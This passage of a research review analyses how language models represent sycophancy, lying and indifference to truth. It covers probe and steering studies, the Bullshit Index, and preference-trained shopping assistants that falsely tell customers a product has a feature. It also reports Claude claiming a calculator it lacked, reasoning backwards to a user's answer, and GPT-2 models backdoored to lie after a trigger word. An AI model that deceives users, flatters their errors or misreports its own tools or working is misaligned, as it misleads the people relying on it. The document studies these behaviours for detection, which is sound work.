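In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues studied three behaviours, which were agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise such as "You are brilliant". They counted a question as known to the model if the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as any other and appeared in at least 80% of 50 samples. They derived a direction for each behaviour from the activations at the end of the responses.

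In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. The network thus seems to represent agreement in general first and distinguish true from false agreement later.

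Steering along the direction for one behaviour mostly affected that behaviour. For example, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the other two behaviours by at most 1.0.

This test distinguishes the two kinds of agreement less well than it seems to. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single direction for agreement would have produced the same pattern, because agreement with true claims could hardly rise and agreement with false claims could hardly fall.

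Their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, avoids this problem. Without steering, the model's replies agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time and with true claims 6.2% of the time. Steering up along the direction for sycophantic agreement raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 points and with true claims by 0.1. Steering up along the direction for genuine agreement raised agreement with misinformation by 0.9 points and with true claims by 2.9. The two directions do have different effects, but the effects are small.

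Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In their factual conversations, the assistant first corrects a false claim, the user pushes back, and the model either holds its position or accepts the claim. In the others, the assistant first declines to take sides on the user's opinion and the model may then endorse it. The researchers trained probes on each kind and tested them on both:

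| Model | Conversations tested | AUROC, probe trained on the same kind | AUROC, probe trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Steering gave the same contrast. The factual and opinion vectors had a cosine similarity of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Gemma, either vector could change either behaviour by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19, while the opinion vector changed them by 11 and 59 points, respectively.

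An opinion with no correct answer contains no falsehood for the falsity signal to detect. If Gemma uses nearly the same direction for opinions and facts, that direction probably represents deferring to the user rather than the user's error. Llama's factual direction could include something about truth, but Baez and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two sets of conversations may explain part of its separation from the opinion direction.

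Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied a simpler kind of pressure. After the model answered a TruthfulQA question, the user wrote "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma-3-4B abandoned about 40% of its correct answers and corrected only about 23% of its wrong ones.

Probes could tell sycophantic replies from firm ones almost anywhere in the network, with an accuracy of up to 99.6% in Gemma's residual stream. Steering along the probes' directions worked best in a small set of attention heads in the middle layers. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned:

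| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

The probes were accurate in the residual stream and the MLP blocks, but their directions there did no better than random directions had done in Llama's attention heads. Some of the probes' accuracy may come from wording, because sycophantic replies often open with an apology. The effective heads attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own conciliatory phrases.

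Genadi and colleagues also compared their direction with one that earlier research had used to make models more truthful, and found an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness improved the model's first and second answers but did little to stop it from switching answers.

### Whether the network registers the error

An experiment can show that a network registers the user's error only if it varies whether the claim is true while keeping the model's agreement the same. The comparisons by Baez and colleagues and by Genadi and colleagues do not do this. In their factual conversations, every model that gave way also endorsed something false, so a probe could succeed by detecting the agreement alone. Their results establish that giving way has its own direction. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) has the same limitation. It detected the sentences where reasoning models commit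 to a user's wrong suggestion with 74–85% accuracy. The paper takes the distinctiveness of these sentences as support for the idea that sycophancy suppresses correct knowledge, but a commitment to the user's view could be distinctive even if no knowledge were suppressed.

Vennemeyer and colleagues held agreement fixed and found that their model's activations distinguished agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 from agreeing that it is 6. However, they measured the activations at the end of the response, when the false answer was already in the text. The model may have detected the error only when processing the finished text, too late to affect the response. By contrasting correct with incorrect opinions, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* also found attention heads that sycophancy shares with lying.

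The best evidence that a model uses the correct answer while abandoning it comes from objections that name no alternative. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" as when the user named an answer. Several of the heads specific to "Are you sure?" strongly encoded the correct answer during the second reply, and restoring their activity from before the objection moved the model back towards that answer. These heads seem to represent the correct answer in order to suppress it, as the override account predicts.

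Even here, the correct answer was also the model's previous answer, which was still in the conversation, so the heads might suppress whatever the model said last, true or not. Running the same test after the model wrongly answers a question it can normally get right would show whether the heads track what it said or what it has stored. They would encode the wrong answer in the first case and the correct one in the second.

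## Answering without regard to truth

Unlike an indifferent model, a model that suppresses its stored answer still uses it. Since indifference is a property of the rule a model follows, measuring it requires comparing many of the model's statements with its stored answers.

### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* makes this comparison using two numbers for each statement. The belief, $p$, is the probability the model gives to the statement being true. The claim, $y$, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The Bullshit Index (BI) is

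$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \sqrt{q(1-q)} \times \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{true}} - \bar{p}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{p}_{\text{true}}$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and $\bar{p}_{\text{false}}$ is its average belief in those it claims are false. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. $r$ is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim, which runs from −1 to +1.

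The correlation between a model's claims and its beliefs is near +1 if the model is honest and near −1 if it consistently lies. The index is near 0 in both cases, because the claims depend on the beliefs and the sign of the correlation doesn't affect the index. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs gets an index near 1.

The researchers measured belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question, such as whether a product has a certain feature, and recording the probability it gave each option as the first token of its answer. They measured the claim by having a second language model read the assistant's reply to the customer and classify what the reply said about the feature.

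Suppose we test three models with the same beliefs on ten statements about capitals. The honest model reports its beliefs, the lying model says the opposite, and the echoing model agrees with a user who thinks Sydney and Istanbul are capitals but knows the other three capitals.

| Statement | Belief | Honest claim | Lying claim | Echoing claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
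| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ankara is the capital of Turkey | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Istanbul is the capital of Turkey | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brasília is the capital of Brazil | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wellington is the capital of New Zealand | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
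| Auckland is the capital of New Zealand | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The standard deviation of the beliefs is 0.4, and each model claims that half the statements are true, so $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is 0.5. The correlations are

$$r_{\text{honest}} = \frac{0.9-0.1}{0.4}\times 0.5 = 1, \quad r_{\text{lying}} = \frac{0.1-0.9}{0.4}\times 0.5 = -1, \quad r_{\text{echoing}} = \frac{0.58-0.42}{0.4}\times 0.5 = 0.2$$

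The honest and lying models both have an index of 0, and the echoing model has an index of 0.8.

### What preference training changed

The researchers used the index to test whether training on human preferences makes models more indifferent to truth. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. Each model played a shopping assistant that could see the listed features of three products. The customer wanted a particular feature but could see only the prices. In 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the cheapest product's listing included the feature, ruled it out or didn't specify it.

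The table gives the percentage of replies claiming that the product had the feature:

| What the listing showed | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Feature not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the listing for the cheapest microwave included no information about the button. Before the training, the model pointed this out. Afterwards, it assured the customer that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

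The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the models had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

This experiment also comes close to a flip test, because the researchers changed only the listing. Between listings with and without the feature, D for Llama-3-8b falls from 0.875 − 0.118 = 0.76 before training to 0.978 − 0.679 = 0.30 after it. For Llama-2-7b, it falls from 0.58 to 0.24. The training therefore removed more than half of the models' dependence on the facts, but not all of it. *Machine Bullshit* describes the trained model as "largely indifferent", which is slightly too strong, because the model still denied the feature or expressed uncertainty in about a third of the cases where it was absent.

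The training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, by 57.8%, and the associated loss to customers nearly doubled. The researchers count paltering as a form of bullshit, but it fits poorly with indifference to truth, because a model that mentions only the true facts that make a product look good is using what it has stored about the product. The increase in paltering may therefore mean that the model used the truth more selectively, even as its direct claims came to depend on it less.

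These results, from two small models trained on a narrow reward, show that rewarding immediate satisfaction can make a model rely less on facts. How far this happens in commercial models depends on what their developers reward.

### Where the index goes wrong

The echoing model in the example got an index of 0.8 only because its user was wrong about two countries. If the user were wrong about one, the correlation would be 0.6 and the index 0.4. If the user knew all five capitals, the index would be 0, the same as for the honest model. The index would also be 0 if the user got all five wrong, but the correlation would then be −1, the same as for a model that always lies. In all these cases the model follows the same rule, "say what the user says", and D is 0.

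The index can also make a lying model look indifferent to truth. A model that lied about Australia and Turkey but told the truth about the other three countries would make exactly the claims in the last column of the table. It would score 0.8 even though it used its beliefs for every answer.

If a model says yes to everything, it never claims that a statement is false, so the index is undefined. A shopping assistant that tells every customer that every product has the feature they want is completely indifferent to truth, but it gets no score. The index is also undefined if the model's beliefs never vary, and it is unreliable if they vary only slightly.

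The last problem may affect the high scores that the researchers report for GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987). They tested these models on scenarios from BullshitEval, in which assistants recommend products or give advice, and kept only those where the prompt stated a fault, such as an investment fund's high risk. The models probably believed most of these statements, which left little variation in belief for the claims to correlate with. The researchers also treated whether the reply disclosed the fault as the "claim", so omitting the fault counted the same as denying it.

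Instructions to reason step by step, or to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, didn't significantly change these scores. *Machine Bullshit* notes that the scores may have been too close to the maximum to show a change. The correlations printed beside the scores also appear to be ten times too large, because a correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52 rather than the reported 0.952, which matches a correlation of −0.048.

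Errors in measuring belief also raise the index. Suppose the test wrongly records two of the honest model's beliefs, as 0.1 for Canberra and 0.9 for Sydney. The model's index rises from 0 to 0.4, which is also the index of an echoing model whose user is wrong about one country. *Machine Bullshit* acknowledges that the probability of a single token may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. Liu and colleagues found that questioning a model and probing its activations sometimes give different answers, so another measure of belief could give a different index. Herrmann and Levinstein also draw on experiments showing the limits of identifying beliefs by any single criterion.

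If preference training made the answers to the belief question less reliable, some of the 0.285 rise would be measurement error. The comparison between listings doesn't use the belief question, so it is the better evidence that the training changed how the models use facts.

The index also ignores how confidently a model makes a claim, because it counts each claim only as true or false. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% sure of each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it writes "The answer is X" every time, so users have no warning that 30% of its answers are wrong. The index also has no value for "the listing doesn't specify", which is the honest reply when a feature is missing from the listing. Even an honest model can have an index above 0. If its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it claims whatever it finds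 more likely than not, its index is about 0.13.

### Real, invented and backward arithmetic

The index uses only a model's output, so it cannot show how the model reached its claims. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it solved arithmetic problems and wrote out its working. For each problem, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features inside the network increased or reduced the activity of others as the model produced a given word. They could then compare the written steps with those in the graph.

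When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched its internal computation. It wrote that it was calculating the square root of 64, and the graph contained features for that calculation leading to the answer.

The model could not directly calculate the cosine of 23423, but when a problem required it, the model gave a value and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation and suggested that the model was guessing. The researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed. For example, the model might have favoured certain digits, because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

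In another version, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. In the square root problem, the model still reached the correct answer when they changed the suggestion.

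Anthropic uses Frankfurt's word "bullshitting" for the invented cosine. But the model had no stored answer and no way to calculate one, so the number is better described as a confabulation. The claim about the calculator is a stronger candidate for indifference, because the model could probably have answered correctly if asked plainly whether it had one. The researchers did not test whether it could, or change what it held true about its tools, so the claim could also be a lie.

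The backward reasoning is better evidence of what determined the answer, because it shows a path from the user's suggestion to the output. On this problem, the model followed the rule "say what the user says". The square root problem suggests that it didn't follow this rule everywhere, since there it had its own calculation and the output followed that instead. The model may have used the user's suggestion only because it had no answer of its own, which is different from having one and ignoring it.

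The researchers chose these three prompts as clear examples and gave them all to one small model. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

Behavioural tests cover more cases but reveal less about each. In one test, Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, hints about the answers to test questions, and found that their written reasoning did not always mention the hints they had used. This shows that written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer, but it does not show what happened inside the network.

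Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that 30–60% of the reasoning steps written by several open models had minimal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions. The study does not show that these steps were bullshit, because it measured their effect on the answer and did not test whether the model wrote them with any regard for what it held true. A model could write a careful and correct step that had no effect on its answer, and it could also invent a step that determined the answer.

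### The dispute over "ChatGPT is bullshit"

Some philosophers think we don't need experiments to show that language models are indifferent to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* describes a 2024 argument by Hicks, Humphries and Slater that models such as ChatGPT produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and think it may produce the hard kind.

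Their main argument has two cases. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that looks like a person wrote it. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its statements are true. The argument applies to true statements as well as false ones, because a convincing speaker will often be right. On this view, a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital is bullshitting just as much as one that names Sydney.

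The argument is weak where it infers how a trained system works from what its designers trained it to do. Hicks and colleagues accept that true sentences are often likely continuations of a text. A network can therefore learn to predict text better by storing and using facts, even if truth was never the explicit goal. Determining whether its answers depend on those facts requires examining the trained network.

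On plain questions, a model's answers often depend on its internal representations of the facts. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This experiment is close to a flip test with a D near +1. Models' ability to lie reliably when instructed is further evidence of this dependence.

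A defender of Hicks and colleagues could reply that this is still not concern for truth, because the Texas features help the model produce a likely word and the model would use a stored falsehood in the same way. That is correct, but an honest person with a false belief also reports what they have stored. If concern for truth requires more, such as checking beliefs against evidence or wanting to get things right, these interventions don't test for it. The two sides then mean different things by "indifference", and only one meaning distinguishes a model that uses its stored answer from one that doesn't.

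Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes a position between the two. Fisher argues that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. Models can do this but need not, and how prone they are to it depends on how they are made. On this view, indifference can vary between models, as the evidence on preference training suggests. But indifference in Fisher's sense differs slightly from a D of zero. Suppose a model registered "Sydney" as false and said it anyway because the user wanted to hear it. The model would have assessed the answer, so it would not be bullshitting by Fisher's definition, though its output might still not depend on the assessment.

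Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Hicks and colleagues' original case fails even on its own terms. Their case depends on a claim about ChatGPT's function, and philosophers disagree about how to determine an artefact's function. Candidates include its designers' aims and its users' purposes, which can differ. For example, a company may train a model to continue text and then sell it as a way to get accurate answers.

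Another objection is that the concept applies only to agents. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that a model has no beliefs and cannot care about anything, so calling it indifferent to truth is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. This is a fair objection to indifference as an attitude. But a D of zero means only that changing the stored answer leaves the output unchanged, which can be true of a mathematical function because a function can be constant in one of its inputs.

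*Machine Bullshit* answers the objection by treating models as agents with "effective" beliefs and intentions, which researchers infer from what the models represent and prioritise. DeVilling places the indifference in the training reward and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". DeVilling's answer has the same weakness as the argument from design, because a reward that does not depend on truth may still produce a network that uses truth.

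The measure requires something to serve as the stored answer. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) examines several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and finds them misguided. It treats whether they have beliefs as an empirical question, which fits with testing what a model has stored and whether the model uses it.

Even if models are agents, the charge of bullshit also does not apply to some of their output. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) points out that Frankfurt's concept concerns assertions, while an apology isn't expected to track truth in the same way. If a chatbot apologises for giving the wrong time in Tokyo and admits that it has no clock, an experimenter can test whether the admission depends on what the model has stored. But "I apologise" makes no comparable claim that the experimenter could flip. One could broaden the concept to cover apologies made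 without regard to whether the speaker did anything wrong, but that would be a different kind of indifference.

### Proving that a path is absent

To show that a model is lying, an experimenter can look for something present in the network, such as a falsity signal that affects the output. Indifference is harder to show because it is the absence of a causal path from the stored answer to the output, and a search may miss a path that exists.

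The value of a failed search depends on how good the method is at finding such paths. Suppose we think it equally likely that a path exists or doesn't, and the method finds an existing path with probability $s$ but never reports one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, then

$$P(\text{no path} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-s)} = \frac{1}{2-s}$$

If the method finds only 20% of existing paths, a failed search raises the probability of indifference from 50% to about 56%. If it finds 90% of them, the probability rises to about 91%.

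We can estimate $s$ by applying the same method to honest answers, where a path should exist. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the square root problem is one such test, and the method found a real calculation there. But this is one success on an easier problem, and the method might be worse at detecting whatever rough calculation a model could make for a large cosine. A better estimate would come from testing many calculations that the model can do and that are about as hard as the cosine, and counting how often the graphs show the calculation.

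The problem is harder when a model can use more than one path to an answer. Anthropic found that Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59 using two paths at once, one that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. An experimenter who searched only for that method would not find it and might wrongly conclude that the model had guessed. Blocking one path from "Canberra" to the output might also have no visible effect if another path could take its place.

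A flip test does not require identifying every route, as long as the change to B reaches all of them. Suppose an experimenter changes the stored answer on 100 independent questions where the user has suggested a different one, and the output never changes. At 95% confidence, the true rate at which such changes affect the output is at most about 3%. The output would then depend little on belief, provided that the same changes do alter the model's answers when the user suggests nothing.

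Even then, user pressure may make the network store or retrieve its answer differently, so a change that works on plain questions may miss the relevant activity under pressure. The case is stronger if the experimenter also shows what determined the output. In the cosine problem, changing the user's suggestion changed the result, and suppressing the features that carried the suggestion weakened the backward calculation. For the capital of Australia, the equivalent would be a model that answers "Melbourne" or "Sydney" depending on which the user suggests, regardless of whether its stored answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney".

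## Telling a lie from ignorance when the words are the same

Researchers usually look for lying inside a network by comparing activations from lies with activations from honest answers. If the question is the capital of Australia, the lie might be "Sydney" and the honest answer "Canberra". These answers differ in honesty, but they also differ in accuracy, in wording and probably in the prompt, which for the lie might include an instruction such as "Tell a lie". If the honest answers come from other questions, those questions may be easier or harder. A probe that separates lies from honest answers could be detecting any of these differences.

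Comparing a lie with an honest mistake controls for the wording and for whether the answer is wrong. Suppose two models are asked for the capital of Australia, and one has "Canberra" stored while the other has no answer stored. If both write "Sydney", they give the same wrong answer. The reply "I do not know the answer" allows a cleaner comparison because it can be true. It is a lie from the model that has "Canberra" stored and honest from the model that has nothing stored, so the two cases differ only in the stored answer.

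### A benchmark with many denials

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes several of its datasets. In one, the model has to convince a user of a claim about itself that contradicts what it holds true. In another, it gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt suggests that the user wants to do harm.

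The most important dataset here is the harm-pressure knowledge report. Each prompt gives the model a hazardous question with four options, followed by the instruction "Tell me whether you know the answer to the question, and nothing else". The same denial counts as a lie if other tests have shown that the model knows the answer, and as honest if they have shown that it doesn't.

Lie probes trained on other kinds of deception do badly on this dataset. Moustafa and colleagues tested five types of these probes on a Mistral model and got AUROC scores between 0.12 and 0.19, so the probes usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on part of the dataset scored 0.94 to 0.95 on the rest.

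That high score is less impressive than it looks, because the wording gives most of the lies away. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, counted the denials from Llama-3.3-70B. They made up 125 of its 139 lies but only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies, since most honest replies were claims to know the answer. A rule that calls every denial a lie would therefore catch 89.9% of the lies and wrongly flag 6.8% of the honest replies, which gives

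$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.899 - 0.068}{2} \approx 0.916$$

without looking inside the model at all.

Al Zami and colleagues built one direction that behaved almost exactly like this rule. They computed it as the difference between the model's average activations when playing characters who deny what they know and when playing characters who are candid about it. At the benchmark's usual threshold, the direction flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know, so it was detecting denials whether or not they were lies.

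To remove this cue, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. A probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.936 on the full dataset at the network's middle layer, but only 0.779 on these identical replies.

### A direction for having the answer

Al Zami and colleagues then looked for a direction that depended on the model's knowledge and not on its words. An AI assistant wrote 60 general questions that a large model can answer and 60 about private and unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. The researchers put each question into the benchmark's template and wrote the model's reply themselves, using the same two denials after every question. To get the knowledge direction, they averaged the activations over the reply and subtracted the average for the unanswerable questions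 from the average for the answerable ones.

The table compares its AUROC on lies and honest denials with the top of the range for 1,000 random directions. Random directions are a better baseline than 0.5 because lies and honest denials answer different questions, and even a random direction can pick up some of that difference.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|
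| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction separates lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral. The Mistral result is the strongest, with 494 lies and 729 honest denials. On Qwen the separation is narrow, with a margin smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The direction fails on Gemma, but that test had just 34 lies, and the replies shared only their opening sentence.

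The direction might still reflect the topic or form of the questions rather than the model's knowledge, since a text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Every question in the benchmark has an answer, so a direction that detected only whether a question was answerable should not have worked there, but one that detected how familiar a question looked would have. Al Zami and colleagues say that their result is consistent with reading the model's knowledge but does not establish it.

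Another benchmark dataset, which uses models trained to know the user's gender but deny knowing it, gives the direction little further support. The direction, rebuilt inside each model, scored 0.861 on the Llama version, a little above the random range, but 0.440 on the Mistral version, which is worse than guessing.

Even if the direction does track knowledge, it may indicate only that the model has the answer, not that the reply is false. The test cannot separate these when every reply is "I do not know the answer", because that reply is false whenever the model has the answer. The full dataset can separate them because it also contains honest claims to know. A falsity signal should be higher for lies than for those claims, while a signal for having the answer should not, since the model has the answer in both cases. On the full dataset the knowledge direction scored 0.865, but the score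 fell to 0.349 when the researchers removed the part of the direction that responded to the wording of a denial. The lower score fits a signal for having the answer better than a falsity signal, although the removal may also have removed some of a falsity signal.

### Which answer the model recognises

The knowledge direction indicates at most that a model has an answer. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tried to recover the answer itself. The method copies a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and checks whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one.

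In the machine version, Dingeto first used multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly to find a direction in its activations that separates right options from wrong ones. Dingeto then took the activations at the last token of each option in a test question. The option that scores highest along the direction is the one the model "recognises". When Dingeto instructed eight open models to answer against what they knew, the recognised option was right 70–87% of the time. On questions they did not know the answer to, it was right 28–40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

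This method compares options within one question, so the difficulty of the question and the instruction to lie cannot favour the right option over the others. Using four options also prevents a probe from finding the right answer by reversing the model's output. That works with two options because the right answer is always the opposite of the lie. One of Dingeto's two-option probes scored 0.985 this way, then fell to chance when he trained it on honest answers and tested it on lies.

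The method can also distinguish wrong answers given in ignorance from those given when the model is withholding an answer it knows. For each wrong answer, Dingeto measured how far the recognised option outscored the option the model gave. A large gap suggests that the model has a different answer stored. On three models trained to withhold answers they knew, this gap separated the two kinds of wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89, compared with 0.52 to 0.66 for a classifier given only the text.

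Dingeto also tested the effect of unlearning, which is further training that aims to remove a subject from a model. After one such procedure, a Gemma model's recognition of the right option fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% on questions whose answers it had never known. When the procedure targeted only cybersecurity, recognition fell to about chance there but stayed at 68% in biology, so the method of measuring recognition still worked.

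Some evidence suggests that the model uses the signal. Adding the direction at the tokens of a wrong option made the model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is modest, and Dingeto did not establish that the model needs the direction to answer.

This is a good version of the recovery test. It shows that a model can give a wrong answer when it can recognise the right one, but not whether the model represented its answer as false. The models trained to withhold answers might have been lying or following a learned reflex.

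### A liar and a model taught only errors

*Rift* compares wrong answers from two small GPT-2 models, an old family of base models. One learned to answer questions correctly, but wrongly after a trigger word. The other learned only wrong answers. If both give the same wrong answer, any internal difference should come from the conflict between the correct answer the first model learned and the wrong one it writes. This comparison is better than the usual one between a lie and a correct answer because both answers are wrong.

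The measure is residual rank. The activations at one layer form a matrix $H$ with one row for each token. A standard decomposition breaks the matrix into separate patterns, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ give the strength of each. Residual rank is the share of the total strength left over after the eight strongest patterns:

$$RR(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

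A high value means that eight patterns describe the activations poorly. *Rift* interprets this as a sign of competing structure, such as a true answer and a false one held at once. The table gives the averages over all layers:

| Model | Knows the truth, no trigger | Knows the truth, with trigger | Learned only errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

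The lying runs had 2.1 to 2.3 times the residual rank of the runs from the model that had learned only errors.

The trigger word could explain this difference. It appears only in the lying runs, and the two conditions without it have almost the same rank, although one produces right answers and the other wrong ones. An extra word also raises residual rank simply by lengthening the prompt, since a matrix has at most as many singular values as rows. If all the singular values were equal, a prompt of 10 tokens would have a residual rank of 1 − 8/10 = 0.20, and a prompt of 12 tokens would have 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. Real singular values are far from equal, but a few more tokens matter most in short prompts like these.

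A better control would put the trigger before both models' questions. Another control would train a model to keep answering correctly after the trigger. If that model's residual rank also rose, the trigger would be enough to explain the result.

*Rift* controls for length in a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lied because a role-play prompt told it to. Padding the honest prompts with a repeated filler word until the lengths matched reduced the ratio between lies and honest answers from 1.49 to 1.33. Each of the 20 lies still had a higher rank than its honest counterpart, so length accounts for only part of the gap in that model. But the padding may be an inadequate control, because a repeated word adds little new structure, whereas a role-play instruction adds many different words.

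It is also uncertain whether the second GPT-2 model didn't know the right answers. GPT-2 was trained on a great deal of web text before it was trained on wrong answers, and *Rift* assumes that the model kept no trace of the right ones. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) explains that this is hard to check because a model may store an answer it doesn't produce. The ideal comparison is a model trained from scratch on text that never mentions the fact. As a practical substitute, that paper uses invented entities, which no model can have seen in training. Invented entities would also improve *Rift*'s experiment. One model could learn the true and false capitals of an invented country, and the other only the false one.

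The samples were small, with 25 facts for training and 20 for testing in the GPT-2 experiments. In the instruction-following models, lies outranked honest answers on 18 of 18 facts in the smallest model and on 40 of 40 and 34 of 34 in two larger ones. Chance is an implausible explanation even for the smallest model's result, since a fair coin would land heads 18 times in a row about once in 262,000 attempts. But all the lies in each comparison used the same kind of prompt, so testing more facts would not remove this confound.

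Ignorance can also raise residual rank. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it averaged 0.208 for hallucinated answers and 0.176 for honest answers to different questions, so in that model the measure seems partly to reflect uncertainty. The measure separated lies from hallucinations more clearly in the larger models. On Phi-3-mini, lies averaged 0.300 and hallucinations 0.198, with no overlap, but the lies again came from role-play prompts.

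### How a wrong label creates a lie

All these comparisons need labels for what the model believes. If someone trains a model to answer "Sydney", the usual label for its answer is "lie", because the original model answered "Canberra". But training could have left the model in several different states:

| What training left in the model | What the answer "Sydney" is | Usual label | Falsity signal |
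|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" is stored, and the model registers the contradiction | A lie | Lie | On |
| "Sydney" has replaced "Canberra" | A sincere error | Lie | Off |
| "Canberra" is stored, but a cue produces "Sydney" without any comparison | A learned reflex | Lie | Off |

A perfect detector of the falsity signal would pass the test only if training had produced a real lie. In the other cases, its correct readings would count as misses. A detector that responded to the cue could get a perfect score without detecting any lies. The trigger model in *Rift* could fall into any of these cases, and some models with similar triggers rate their own false answers as true.

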